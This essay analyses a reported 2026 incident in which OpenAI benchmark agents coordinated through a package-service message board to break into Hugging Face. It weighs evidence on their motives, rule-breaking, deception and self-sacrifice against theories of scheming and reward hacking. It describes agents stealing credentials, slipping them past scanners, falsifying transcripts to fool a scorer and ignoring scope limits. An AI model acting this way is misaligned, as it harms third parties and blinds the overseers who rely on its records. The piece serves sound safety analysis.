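*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) offers a way to sort claims without putting numbers on them. It applies theories from criminology to 18 AI incidents and separates evidence of what an agent did from evidence of why. It distinguishes three levels of support for an explanation. At the first, the explanation fits the pattern of events; at the second, it accounts for them at least as well as its rivals do; and at the third, there is evidence that distinguishes it from those rivals. The paper treats only the third level as causal support.

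Much commentary on the incident reaches only the lowest of these levels. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology matches the incident to its own list of warning signs, including "unauthorized resource acquisition" and "goal misgeneralization". The agents' use of the internet and of Hugging Face's servers clearly fits the first. Goal misgeneralisation is a claim about cause, namely that a model has drawn the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment described in the safety report, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The July agents might instead have acted as they did because their training rewarded the wrong thing, which the safety report calls goal misspecification. Telling the two causes apart would take evidence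 about training, which was outside the scope of METR's investigation.

### How much can one incident reveal about the rate?

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so even very rare behaviour is likely to appear in at least one of them. If each run has the same chance *p* of a serious escape and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in *N* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

In 30,000 runs, a number chosen for illustration, the chance of seeing at least one escape is about 95% if the escape rate is one in 10,000 per run, and nearly 100% if it is one in 1,000. Seeing at least one escape is therefore almost no evidence for one of these rates over the other, though they differ tenfold. It is evidence against extremely low rates, because at one in a million per run, the chance of seeing any escape would be only 3%.

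In July the runs did affect one another. About 700 agents, at most a few per cent of those launched, joined the attack on Hugging Face, many of them after reading on the message board what others had found. That percentage therefore doesn't measure how likely an agent working alone would have been to break in. Bouke notes that even without a shared channel, agents may succeed or fail together because they run on the same model or in the same environment.

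Other developers and testers have published better figures for how many test runs their incidents came from. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three cases in which its models intruded on real companies, or about one in 47,000. The UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. The second rate is almost 4,000 times the first, but the two measure different things. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the UK institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. It also counted a wider range of actions. Anthropic's models got out because of a misconfiguration at an outside testing company. If most of Anthropic's other runs offered no way out, its rate per opportunity would be much higher than one in 47,000. Lemieux and Abouzeid count four Anthropic incidents, including one disclosed later, but this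 barely changes the comparison.

Known incidents are also a skewed sample. Agents acted outside their permitted scope in 20 of the 22 incidents Bouke examined. In the other two, both designed experiments, the effects stayed inside the sandbox. Incident reports tend to start with a successful attempt and rarely include the number of failed ones, so Bouke could not estimate how often agents try to exceed that scope. Eighteen of the 22 incidents happened in evaluations or internal tests, and only one in ordinary deployment. That could be because deployed agents behave better, or because developers watch tests more closely than deployments.

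An incident also becomes known only if someone notices and discloses it. Dramatic cases are the most likely to become public, which can make agents look more dangerous than they usually are. Incidents that agents successfully hide are never counted, which makes agents look less dangerous. If agents get better at evading detection, the number of known incidents could fall while the actual number rises.

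## Did the agents go rogue, or do what they were told?

When OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, many headlines said that an AI had "gone rogue". Some experts objected. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, denied that the AI ran amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He added that it cheated to get around a difficulty. In a post quoted by the news site Common Dreams, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that words like "rogue" stop people from telling autonomy apart from a faulty reward function (the rule that scores a model's behaviour in training). In her view, the AI was working on a task "it was directed and given access to do".

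Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disagreed in the same Scientific American article. In his view, breaking into an outside firm was clearly an unacceptable way to pass the test. He accepts the word "rogue" for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not for a model with malicious goals of its own. Peter Wildeford wrote that "the AI itself was the attacker," since nobody had set out to do harm with an AI.

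All four were commenting before the August reports came out, so they knew little about the agents' instructions and almost nothing about their reasoning.

### What did the instructions say?

OpenAI hasn't published the exact wording of the agents' instructions, but according to METR, the agents had to use the specified vulnerability or fail. That ruled out both other ways into the same target and attacking another company. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR looked for agents that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, and found none in the transcripts it checked.

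Khlaaf's point about access is partly right. OpenAI asked the agents to hack something, removed the filters that would normally have stopped them, and connected them all to the same package service. The permissions the agents needed to install software were enough to let them post on the message board there. But OpenAI did not give them internet access or a Hugging Face account. To get those, the agents had to exploit flaws in the package service and use other people's credentials.

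The agents received some orders to attack Hugging Face, but these came from other agents. METR notes that agents on the message board may have taken such requests as instructions. An agent that joined the attack for this reason was doing what it was told, but the agents giving the orders had no authority to do so.

### How did a test lead to Hugging Face?

The behavior usually began with an impossible task. The agent that started the main message board had to exploit a bug in a program that discards the output the bug affects. About seven hours after it began experimenting with the package service, it concluded that the bug could never get it the flag and posted a request for ideas.

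Agents in this position had ordinary reasons to look outside the sandbox. Their tasks involved weaknesses in real software, so they often thought of downloading another version of the program or looking up instructions for attacking it. METR says this led them to the package service, where they found the message board and each other.

Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested that the flags came from a formula, and that public information about ExploitGym was enough to work out the flag for any task. Another agent later extracted a real flag from its target and confirmed that it matched the one the formula produced. According to METR, the agents had a way to cheat on any task within four hours.

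The agents didn't think capturing the flag would be enough, because they had read the ExploitGym paper. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes capturing the flag as "necessary but not sufficient". A second AI agent acts as a judge. It reads the full record of the attempt and everything the first agent produced, and doesn't pass an agent that found an easier way in instead of using the intended vulnerability.

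The July agents called such a scorer "causal" because it would check what had led to the flag. They expected it to reject a flag they had merely calculated. They also thought it might disqualify them for having seen the calculated flag, even if they later staged a convincing attack, because it could find the flag's first appearance in the transcript. Agents that had seen their flag described themselves as "poisoned", and some warned newcomers not to look.

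They now needed to make a fake success look genuine and remove the evidence that they had already seen the flag. They tried to replace their targets with easier ones, falsify their transcripts and interfere with the scorer. They thought records of other test runs might show them how the scorer worked.

That led them to Hugging Face. On the morning of 9 July, the agent that had started the message board came across a restricted dataset there containing another model's attempts at CyberGym. It asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials, and other agents began searching for some.

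A few agents hoped to find clues and also to replace the ExploitGym targets with easier versions. One of the main coordinators thought this could work because Hugging Face's systems might be involved in running the targets. METR couldn't work out why some agents believed the systems were involved. The agents the coordinator sent to investigate found no connection.

The agents were trying to fool a judge that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the benchmark checked only whether the flag was correct, so an agent could have passed by submitting the one it had calculated. According to OpenAI, most agents already had the correct flag, and in many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding it. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, and OpenAI calls this a "failed metagame", where metagaming means reasoning about how a test works in order to score well.

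The agents had good reason to make this mistake. The paper described the check, and according to their instructions, other methods would fail. OpenAI had stated a rule against cheating but didn't enforce it, and agents that believed it was enforced went to much greater lengths to cheat than they needed to.

A real check would have stopped the calculated flags from counting, but it might not have prevented the attack, since the agents were already trying to defeat a check. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a later benchmark that cites OpenAI's experience, checks how an agent obtained its flag, isolates the test environment and restricts outside access.

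### What did the agents hope to find?

METR had its analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents and record every motive each one expressed. All 100 had joined the attack between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on 11 July, the hour when the most agents joined.

| Motive for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
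| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Agents expressed between three and four of these motives on average. The analysis agents also identified each agent's main motive. For about 60% of agents, it was understanding the scorer or getting its source code, and for roughly 30%, it was finding solutions or other agents' transcripts.

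METR didn't have time to check these labels closely, and the top two categories are hard to separate because an agent might want another agent's transcript either to get the solution or to learn about the scoring. The sample also leaves out the agents that started the attack, which was already under way by that hour. Those agents may have had different reasons from the ones that joined later.

OpenAI puts more weight on stolen solutions. In its blog post, it calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, and in its technical report, it says the models tried to find or steal a solution at Hugging Face. This is close to the company's first account in July. But OpenAI also says in the blog post that most agents already had the flag, and that many continued because of what they believed about the scorer.

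Both accounts could be true of the same agent. A full solution to an ExploitGym task is a working attack through the intended vulnerability, which would have satisfied the imagined judge when a flag alone would not. An agent that believed in the judge therefore had a use for both someone else's solution and information about the scoring. But many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to expect a solution to exist. This favours METR's view that the scorer mattered more.

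The question isn't settled. Lemieux and Abouzeid compare the explanations from Hugging Face, METR and OpenAI, and express high confidence about who carried out the attack but only medium confidence about why. They treat an agent's written reasoning only as its account of what it did, because research has found that such accounts can misstate what drove a model's behaviour.

An agent that only wants to steal an answer can stop once it has one. The incident is more worrying if the agents studied the scorer in order to fool it, because they were then working against the process meant to keep them honest. In her 2022 argument about AI takeover, Ajeya Cotra predicted that reward hacking would develop in this direction as models became more capable.

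### Why didn't they give up?

Most of the trouble came from tasks that no model had solved. OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were unsolved. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that unsolved tasks aren't necessarily impossible. ExploitGym is hard. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the best model solved 157 of the 898 tasks with two hours for each. But ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, which would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well over the 198 that went unsolved. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however an agent got it, so models may have "solved" some impossible tasks by other routes.

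A hopeless task was also not enough to make an agent join in. Even if OpenAI had launched only 20,000 agents and spread them evenly across the benchmark, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task, far more than the 1,200 or so that used the message board.

Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to take part in the message board. OpenAI had given its agents different limits on how much reasoning they could do, some of them far higher than its customers get. One possible explanation is that an agent that works for longer has more opportunities to come across the board. Another is that repeated failure makes an agent more willing to try forbidden methods. OpenAI did find that some agents turned to riskier methods as they went on, and that they rarely gave up on a task.

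In the tests, an agent with a broken task could only keep trying or fail. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that agents need an approved way to stop, such as credit for identifying a task as broken, and they report that OpenAI has since begun to reward agents for stopping safely.

OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar behaviour in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It was allowed to send inputs to the hidden program and compare the outputs with its own. Instead, it found a flaw in the setup, got hold of the original and copied it into its answer. In its chain of thought, the agent briefly questioned whether this was allowed, then decided it was fine. The copied answer earned a reward, which made the model more likely to behave this way again.

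When OpenAI searched the records of a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that this kind of cheating had become more common as training went on. Attempts to probe off-limits systems had also become more common, especially when the tools an agent expected were missing or broken. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks but can't catch them all at this scale. It also says cheating is hard to distinguish from legitimate problem-solving, because developers often want a capable agent to find a shortcut they hadn't thought of.

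These findings support Khlaaf's diagnosis of a faulty reward function but don't prove it. Cheating could have increased during training without causing what happened in July. OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed", and METR couldn't check whether they did.

Even if the diagnosis is right, the agents did not follow all their instructions. OpenAI compares their behaviour to a case from a decade ago, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. That agent had only its score to go on, whereas the July agents also had written instructions and pursued the score in ways those instructions ruled out.

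OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as an "outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Even if that combination was rare, none of the three conditions was unusual. More than a fifth of the benchmark was unsolved, OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May.

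### Is this evidence for instrumental convergence?

The July agents sought access, as the theory would predict, and they seem to have wanted it mainly to pass their tests. The coordinator trying to reach the ExploitGym targets through Hugging Face appeared to lose interest when it found no connection. METR thinks the lack of useful results also helped reduce activity across the attack, although many of the agents' runs had ended by then.

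But the agents often had only a vague idea of how more access would help. The agent that first ran commands on a Hugging Face server reasoned that old logs might contain "novel exploration" even if every earlier attempt had failed. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and instead collected information and credentials that might help the group. One noted that it had started with a hacking challenge and "diverged".

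This is better evidence for the theory than a single stolen password would be. An agent that expects access to be useful for almost anything has a reason to collect it before it has a plan, and many of these agents did. But the training findings suggest a simpler explanation. If training rewarded the model for probing its surroundings whenever it got stuck, it may have done so out of habit, with little thought about what the access was for. We can't tell from the published reasoning which explanation is right.

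The incident also can't show that different goals lead to the same behaviour, because the agents had nearly the same goals. Nearly all ran on one model, and they all started out trying to pass the same benchmark. Some also deliberately risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others, which is the opposite of the self-preservation drive Omohundro predicted.

### Which sense of "rogue" fits?

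Woodward is right that the behaviour came from the agents trying to pass a test OpenAI had set them. METR recorded no motives involving hostility to people or a wish to be free of OpenAI. So the agents did not go rogue in the sense of turning against their makers.

He is wrong that the agents did what they were asked. OpenAI asked them to attack one program in one way, and an agent that followed those instructions would have failed any impossible task. Hobbhahn's use of "rogue" fits better, because the agents went far beyond anything OpenAI had authorised, in pursuit of a goal that OpenAI had given them. People already call a trader "rogue" for breaking a bank's rules to make bigger profits. The bank's bonuses may have encouraged the trades, but the bank didn't authorise them.

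## Did the agents know they were breaking the rules, and whom did they try to deceive?

Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was not part of their task, but attacked it anyway. One noted that breaking into other companies' infrastructure was "outside intended scope," then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another, in METR's paraphrase, admitted that its plan would not use the permitted vulnerability, but kept the plan as a backup because the task might be impossible.

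Both of the first agent's points were probably true, but neither meant that OpenAI or Hugging Face would allow the attack, and the agent didn't argue that they would.

We don't know what share of the agents understood this. METR checked only 10 to 30 transcripts from its earlier, smaller set, and it reports the result as "often" without a percentage. It's also hard to tell whether an agent that called something out of scope cared about the harm to Hugging Face or only about failing the test if the scorer found out. Some agents mixed the two concerns. One considered deleting evidence from its transcript and asked itself whether that would be ethical, then observed that the change would probably be detectable.

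### Which agents held back?

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, some perhaps only briefly. The rest didn't necessarily refuse, and METR describes only one agent that decided to stay out altogether on ethical grounds. That agent had found a Hugging Face account uploading malicious datasets, guessed that another agent controlled the account, and concluded that this was malicious activity it should avoid.

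A second agent obtained a key that would have let it reboot or delete the machines running Hugging Face's services. It decided not to use the key that way because of the "huge ethical risks", in METR's paraphrase, but it kept investigating Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials. As far as METR knows, it never rebooted or deleted anything.

In the third case, one agent found that the server the agents had taken over at Modal had access to email credentials, and it considered writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might count as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving something away), so it asked the message board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email for that reason, and the first agent dropped the idea.

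The agent that vetoed sending a polite email went by the name 38148C, as did the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials and built the first malicious dataset. METR found that a name on the board usually belonged to one agent throughout, so these were probably the same agent.

In the second and third cases, the agents objected to deleting machines and to approaching a stranger, but not to using stolen credentials. Not all agents objected to approaching people. One that wanted access to a restricted dataset chose to ask from a stolen Hugging Face account that looked well established, because a request from that account was more likely to succeed. METR found a few other agents that adjusted their methods for ethical reasons while continuing the attack, and concluded that such concerns only rarely limited what agents did.

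### Why did no agent alert a person?

METR also had its analysis agents search all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts for any agent that tried to warn a person about the hacking or cheating, or considered doing so. The search returned ten results, some of them false alarms. Between three and six agents, less than half a per cent of the total, had considered warning someone, and none of them tried to.

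The analysis agents identified three reasons why some agents did not report security problems. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job. One noticed exposed credentials, wondered whether to report them and decided that this was not its task. Others saw no way to report. An agent that recognised a major security breach at Hugging Face wrote, "We can notify? No user." It told itself not to use the secrets it had found, but didn't alert anyone. Finally, some agents took their concerns to the message board instead. One that saw a private key in some logs called on the other agents to contain the problem urgently. METR says such agents treated the board as a reasonable authority, although the attack was being organised there.

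The second reason is somewhat persuasive, because these were automated tests and METR doesn't mention any way for an agent to contact staff. But the agents never looked for one, even though they searched hard for ways to get almost everything else they wanted. By 9 July they could reach the public internet, and at some point at least one of them had email credentials.

Almost none of the agents considered telling anyone, which suggests that they hardly thought about people. If many had considered it and decided to keep quiet, that would suggest they wanted to keep people from finding out.

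### Whom were they trying to fool?

The agents tried hardest to hide things from the automated scorer, which they expected to read their transcripts. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the transcripts, and in every such case METR saw, the aim was to trick the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries.

At least a dozen agents worked together to develop techniques for falsifying their own transcripts, and nearly a hundred reproduced them. By the end of 9 July, at least 30 agents had falsified something in their transcripts. Typically, an agent replaced a command's real output with a word it had chosen, to see whether this would work. METR found no agent that had used the technique to fake a successful attack. One agent asked whether it could be used that way. The agent that had announced the technique said it could, but advised against trying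 it yet, because a failed attempt might spoil the asking agent's chances with the scorer.

Agents that had already seen their flag had a harder problem, because they wanted to remove entries already recorded. Many edited or deleted the logs they could reach, though they usually recognised that the scorer probably relied on other logs. METR saw no sign that any agent had rewritten its real transcript by 13 July, but it can't rule out that some did so later, when agents had gained more control over OpenAI's systems.

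The two August reports differ on whether the tampering had any effect. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. METR says agents altered the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received, or if OpenAI hadn't observed the cases METR found, but neither report explains the difference.

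Agents also reasoned very frequently about getting past automated security checks, according to the analysis agents. They tried to get stolen credentials past a scanner designed to spot them, to avoid Hugging Face's blocks on suspicious connections, and to fake health checks on OpenAI's infrastructure. In the examples METR saw, an agent dealt with whatever check was blocking its next step and showed no sign of a longer plan to stay hidden. These examples come from the smaller set of transcripts, and METR isn't confident that its search would have caught anything more sophisticated.

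Attempts to deceive people were rare, and the evidence for them is weaker. The clearest cases were malicious uploads with misleading descriptions. The agent that altered a private Hugging Face repository on 13 July described the change as temporary diagnostics, and another described a malicious file as a test of how a format was read. Such descriptions are normally meant for other programmers, so these agents were probably trying to look harmless to Hugging Face's staff.

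Other cases are more ambiguous. One agent considered keeping a method off the message board until it had finished using it, in case the "swarm" found out and the weakness was patched. METR thinks the agent may have been worried that another agent would alert people. Another agent preferred a version of its code that would look "less suspicious", but an analysis agent argued that the agent was thinking of an automated filter. OpenAI also reports that an agent encrypted a stolen archive before storing it in a public dataset. Encryption would hide the contents from both people and scanners, and OpenAI doesn't say which the agent was concerned about.

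The strongest of these examples were aimed at Hugging Face or at others the agents were attacking. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to evade detection by people in general, and OpenAI found "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers".

### Why did they leave their reasoning in plain view?

The agents falsified records of their actions, but METR found none that tried to disguise their chain of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. One agent planning to manipulate the evidence wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR isn't sure why the agents assumed scorers wouldn't see their chain of thought. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise models for what they write there, and METR suggests that the agents may have learned from this that scorers don't look at it. They could also have got the idea from the ExploitGym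 paper.

Investigators could establish whom the agents meant to deceive only because the agents wrote it in their reasoning. A falsified transcript looks the same whether the agent was trying to fool a program or a person. OpenAI describes the models as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about deceiving the graders. OpenAI also says that if its current chain-of-thought monitor had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

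The same dependence limits what investigators can say about deceiving people. An agent that never wrote down a plan to deceive people would have left little for them to find, and the AI model that did most of the searching tended to overlook or excuse deception. METR says it can't rule out much clearer cases, especially if there were only a few. Still, these agents wrote openly about stolen credentials, faked evidence and sabotaging the scorer, so it would be odd if many of them had also plotted against OpenAI's staff without writing about it.

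### Was it scheming?

To count as schemers, the July agents would have had to pursue a goal of their own, hide it, and mislead the people in charge. According to a summary, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research similarly defined scheming as covert action (deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information) in pursuit of long-term goals.

The agents were mostly pursuing OpenAI's goal, since they were trying to pass its test. The nearest thing to a goal of their own was helping one another, which some did even though it hurt their own runs. Some also aimed to build up the group's general capabilities with no particular use in mind, which is closer to the open-ended ambition people worry about in a schemer. But most of this shared work was meant to beat the ExploitGym scorer. METR reports no agent that had a goal beyond the end of the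 tests.

The agents were covert in some ways. Falsifying a transcript to fool a scorer fits the 2025 definition of covert action because it distorts information relevant to the task. But the agents also discussed their plans in their chains of thought and in tens of thousands of messages stored on OpenAI's systems. An agent trying to hide its plans from OpenAI would have had good reason to avoid both.

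The scorer evaluated the agents for OpenAI's researchers, so successful tampering would have given the researchers false results. In that sense, the agents were prepared to mislead the researchers, even if they were thinking only about the scorer.

The false results would also have made the models look better at hacking than they were. OpenAI used these tests to decide what safeguards a model needed, so a model that wanted more freedom would have had a reason to do badly on them. The agents tried to do well, as we would expect if they cared about the score.

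Joe Carlsmith's version of scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can gain power later, is harder to test here. The July agents weren't behaving well, and we can't learn from their transcripts why the same model behaved as it did elsewhere. But METR reports nothing from the agents' reasoning that suggests such a plan.

On the published evidence, this was deception but probably not scheming. In July, a month before METR reported the tampering, the AI safety researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that the incident showed no sign of scheming or of trying to mislead the model's users. For him, the serious worry is a model that pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. His view on scheming still holds up, but we now know that the agents put a great deal of work into misleading the system that OpenAI's researchers would have relied on to judge them.

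### Is it a short step from fooling a grader to fooling people?

OpenAI discusses the tampering as a form of reward hacking. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a July blog post, likewise describes the break-in as an attempt to cheat on a test. On this reading, the agents used deception, like the stolen credentials, to pass the test, and they deceived the scorer because they thought it could keep them from passing. If developers stopped rewarding cheating, models would have much less reason to deceive anyone.

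Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, finds this less reassuring. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she accepts that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. But the techniques they were developing would have affected the same transcripts a person might review. She thinks the agents "easily could have" hidden their tracks much better if they had focused on human investigators.

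The evidence supports what she says about the techniques. Falsified entries ended up in transcripts that human investigators relied on, and the investigators didn't notice until their third visit. But those entries were only simple tests, so we don't know how well a serious attempt to deceive people would have worked.

Her claim about what the agents would have been willing to do is less certain. The veto on the email suggests that at least two of them saw deceiving a person as worse than deceiving a machine. But the misleading descriptions and the carefully chosen stolen account show that others were willing to mislead people at Hugging Face when it was useful. The agents also had little reason to deceive OpenAI's staff, because they didn't expect a person to mark their work and nobody was trying to stop them. The fact that they didn't do so is therefore weak evidence of how they would have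 behaved if they had needed a human reviewer's approval to pass.

In a comparable test where a person was the obstacle, another company's model did deceive that person. Semafor reports that, during safety testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote malicious code and created fake accounts to urge a human developer to add it to a project. The model then lied, claiming the code was an innocent mistake. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that the project's owner spotted the code and rejected it. It also cautions that many of this year's attacks involved models with their usual cybersecurity safeguards turned off.

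That was a different model with a different task, so it doesn't settle what OpenAI's agents would have done. A direct test would be to give the internal research model impossible tasks, tell it that a person will read its transcript, and see whether it tries to fool the reader. But OpenAI has cut off access to the model, even for its own researchers.

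## How did agents that were meant to be isolated come to act together?

OpenAI meant each ExploitGym agent to work alone, but the agents all installed software from the same package service, and any agent that looked through it could see what the others were fetching. An agent could therefore tell that others were running before any of them had written a message.

### From stray notes to a message board

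The note-writing began during training in May. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access to open them. While trying to get out through the package service, it happened to leave a file there. Four days later, in another training run, an agent needed a protein file it couldn't reach. It left a note asking any agent that had the file to "upload if found!", although it thought this probably wouldn't work. By 13 May, other agents had found notes like this and were adding their own. OpenAI had given them a shared login for installing software, so they could leave notes without hacking anything.

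The agent with the Google Drive links wasn't writing to anyone, but Gizmodo's *How groupthink, altruism and peer pressure led OpenAI models* traces the whole affair to it. METR counted a little over 70,000 messages and files on the main July board, far fewer than the "billions of notes" the article says the agents shared.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI discovered the messages in early July and stopped the agents from posting. But OpenAI later said that one of its teams had seen an agent using the board in late May, and that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand what the board was. It said they wiped the board only as a side effect of rebuilding the package service.

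After the rebuild, agents could still create folders in the service and put messages in the folder names. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task used a folder name to ask for ideas. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task. Its message was so terse that a person could hardly have understood it, but other agents quickly worked out how to post their own. METR suggests that agents understood such messages because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

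Other agents had started a board by a different method about five hours before PHASEONE10841 did, but it never became as popular. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra counts two more boards in the package service and at least two places on the open internet where agents exchanged messages, so closing the main board might not have stopped the agents from communicating for long.

About 1,200 agents had used the main board by the end of 13 July. More than half of their messages shared information or ideas, and about a quarter asked for something. When an agent first got Hugging Face's servers to reveal private files on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were already involved in the attack, and that share quickly rose to over 90%. Many of these agents had already spent a long time looking for ways to cheat, so their readiness to join is weak evidence of what an agent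 with a solvable task would have done.

### Who was in charge?

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the board, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, so it could do far more work before its run ended. PHASEONE10841 posted its notes for the new agent, reasoning that it "can take over research". The new agent thanked PHASEONE10841 and began assigning work to other agents.

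The board had several influential organisers and no overall leader, although Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the successor "the new boss" of a "sprawling hierarchy". Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. But METR estimates that the successor sent only about 20% of all assignments on 9 July and 5% by 11 July. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, including JAN183411, the first agent to run its own commands on the company's servers.

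Agents developed rules for sharing equipment and work. They could post HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to block a plan, and some files had an "owner", the only agent that was supposed to change them. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate with a spare copy looked up how long agents had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

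On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action it hadn't intended. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys for checking their signatures, and together they had sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had been honest about its name. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

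### Where coordination broke down

The rules often failed. One agent proposed a risky action and promised to stop if anyone vetoed it, but it allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. Nobody answered in time, so it went ahead. Another complained that a fellow attacker was blocking its work on Hugging Face's servers and had ignored requests to pause. A third found that someone had overwritten its files despite a HOLD, and suspected that whoever did it was reckless or malicious.

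Agents also misled one another by mistake. Some set up automatic alerts to detect the scorer, triggered the alerts themselves and then apologised to the board. Others tried to predict when their sandboxes would reset, wrongly attributing the resets first to memory errors and then to a regular schedule. One persuaded others to hurry their experiments by warning of a wave of resets that never came.

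### Agents that gave up their own runs

An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not normally see how the scorer worked. An agent called 49903 realised that agents could use the board to get around this. Before submitting, an agent could leave behind a script that would report on the scorer to the others. The script brought no benefit to the agent that left it, and a faulty one could interfere with the scoring and make that agent fail. One agent reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that it would never see the result but that leaving the script would be altruistic.

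Agent 49903 deleted the script for its own experiment minutes before submitting, because it decided that the script had more than a 10% chance of spoiling its result and would probably achieve little. Other agents had tried the idea, but interest faded until PHASEONE10841's successor revived it and told other agents to recruit volunteers that were almost out of budget. On 11 July, after a dozen or more agents had offered help, one volunteer's script sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

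Other experiments were riskier. Some agents tried to crash the program they were supposed to attack, hoping that an easier version would replace it. If the plan didn't work, they would almost certainly fail their task. One agent approved such a test only if the volunteer would accept "permadeath". In another experiment, one agent urged a second to try to force a reset of its sandbox. The second agent announced what it was about to do and never posted again. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning against repeating the test.

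Some agents needed persuading. One promised to crash its target because "We should obey collective", then tried to delay for two hours. A second agent asked it to keep its promise, arguing that it had no chance of passing anyway and that the result "saves hundreds". The reluctant agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it decided to go ahead. METR did not confirm that it crashed the target. Another agent, which had a very large budget left, agreed to end its run early after others told it to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". It reasoned that its "own utility" might already be near zero.

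These sacrifices are less impressive than they sound, because the volunteers had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget, and some volunteers thought the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did. But they also had little to gain, and an agent that cared only about its own score could have refused or kept looking for another way to pass.

The sacrifices are a problem for threat models that assume, as Omohundro argued, that each AI will protect itself to achieve its goal. An agent has much less reason to protect itself if other agents will continue the work. It might even advance its goal by ending its own run, so a willingness to stop doesn't show that an agent is safe.

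Relying on agents to compete with one another would also be risky. METR saw no sign of agents free-riding on the group's work, and agents rarely traded favours explicitly. If a company uses AI agents to monitor other agents, the monitors might collude with those agents. METR worried that reading the transcripts might have encouraged its own GPT-5.6 Sol analysts to collude with the agents they were studying.

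### Why did they help one another?

OpenAI says the agents applied a lesson from training too broadly. It trains its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found their own ways to communicate, and training reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the internal research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The agents that created the new board also ran on a model OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use.

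This explains why the agents thought of using a message board better than it explains why some gave up their own runs. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that reward hacking alone can't explain why an agent would lower its own score. It suggests that OpenAI trained agents in groups and rewarded the group's success even when one member lost out. That would fit the behaviour, but OpenAI hasn't said how it divided rewards among agents that worked together.

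A second explanation is that the agents were nearly all copies of one model. *Liquid intelligence*, another LessWrong post, argues that an agent has a strong reason to cooperate with a copy of itself, because the copy will probably make the same choice.

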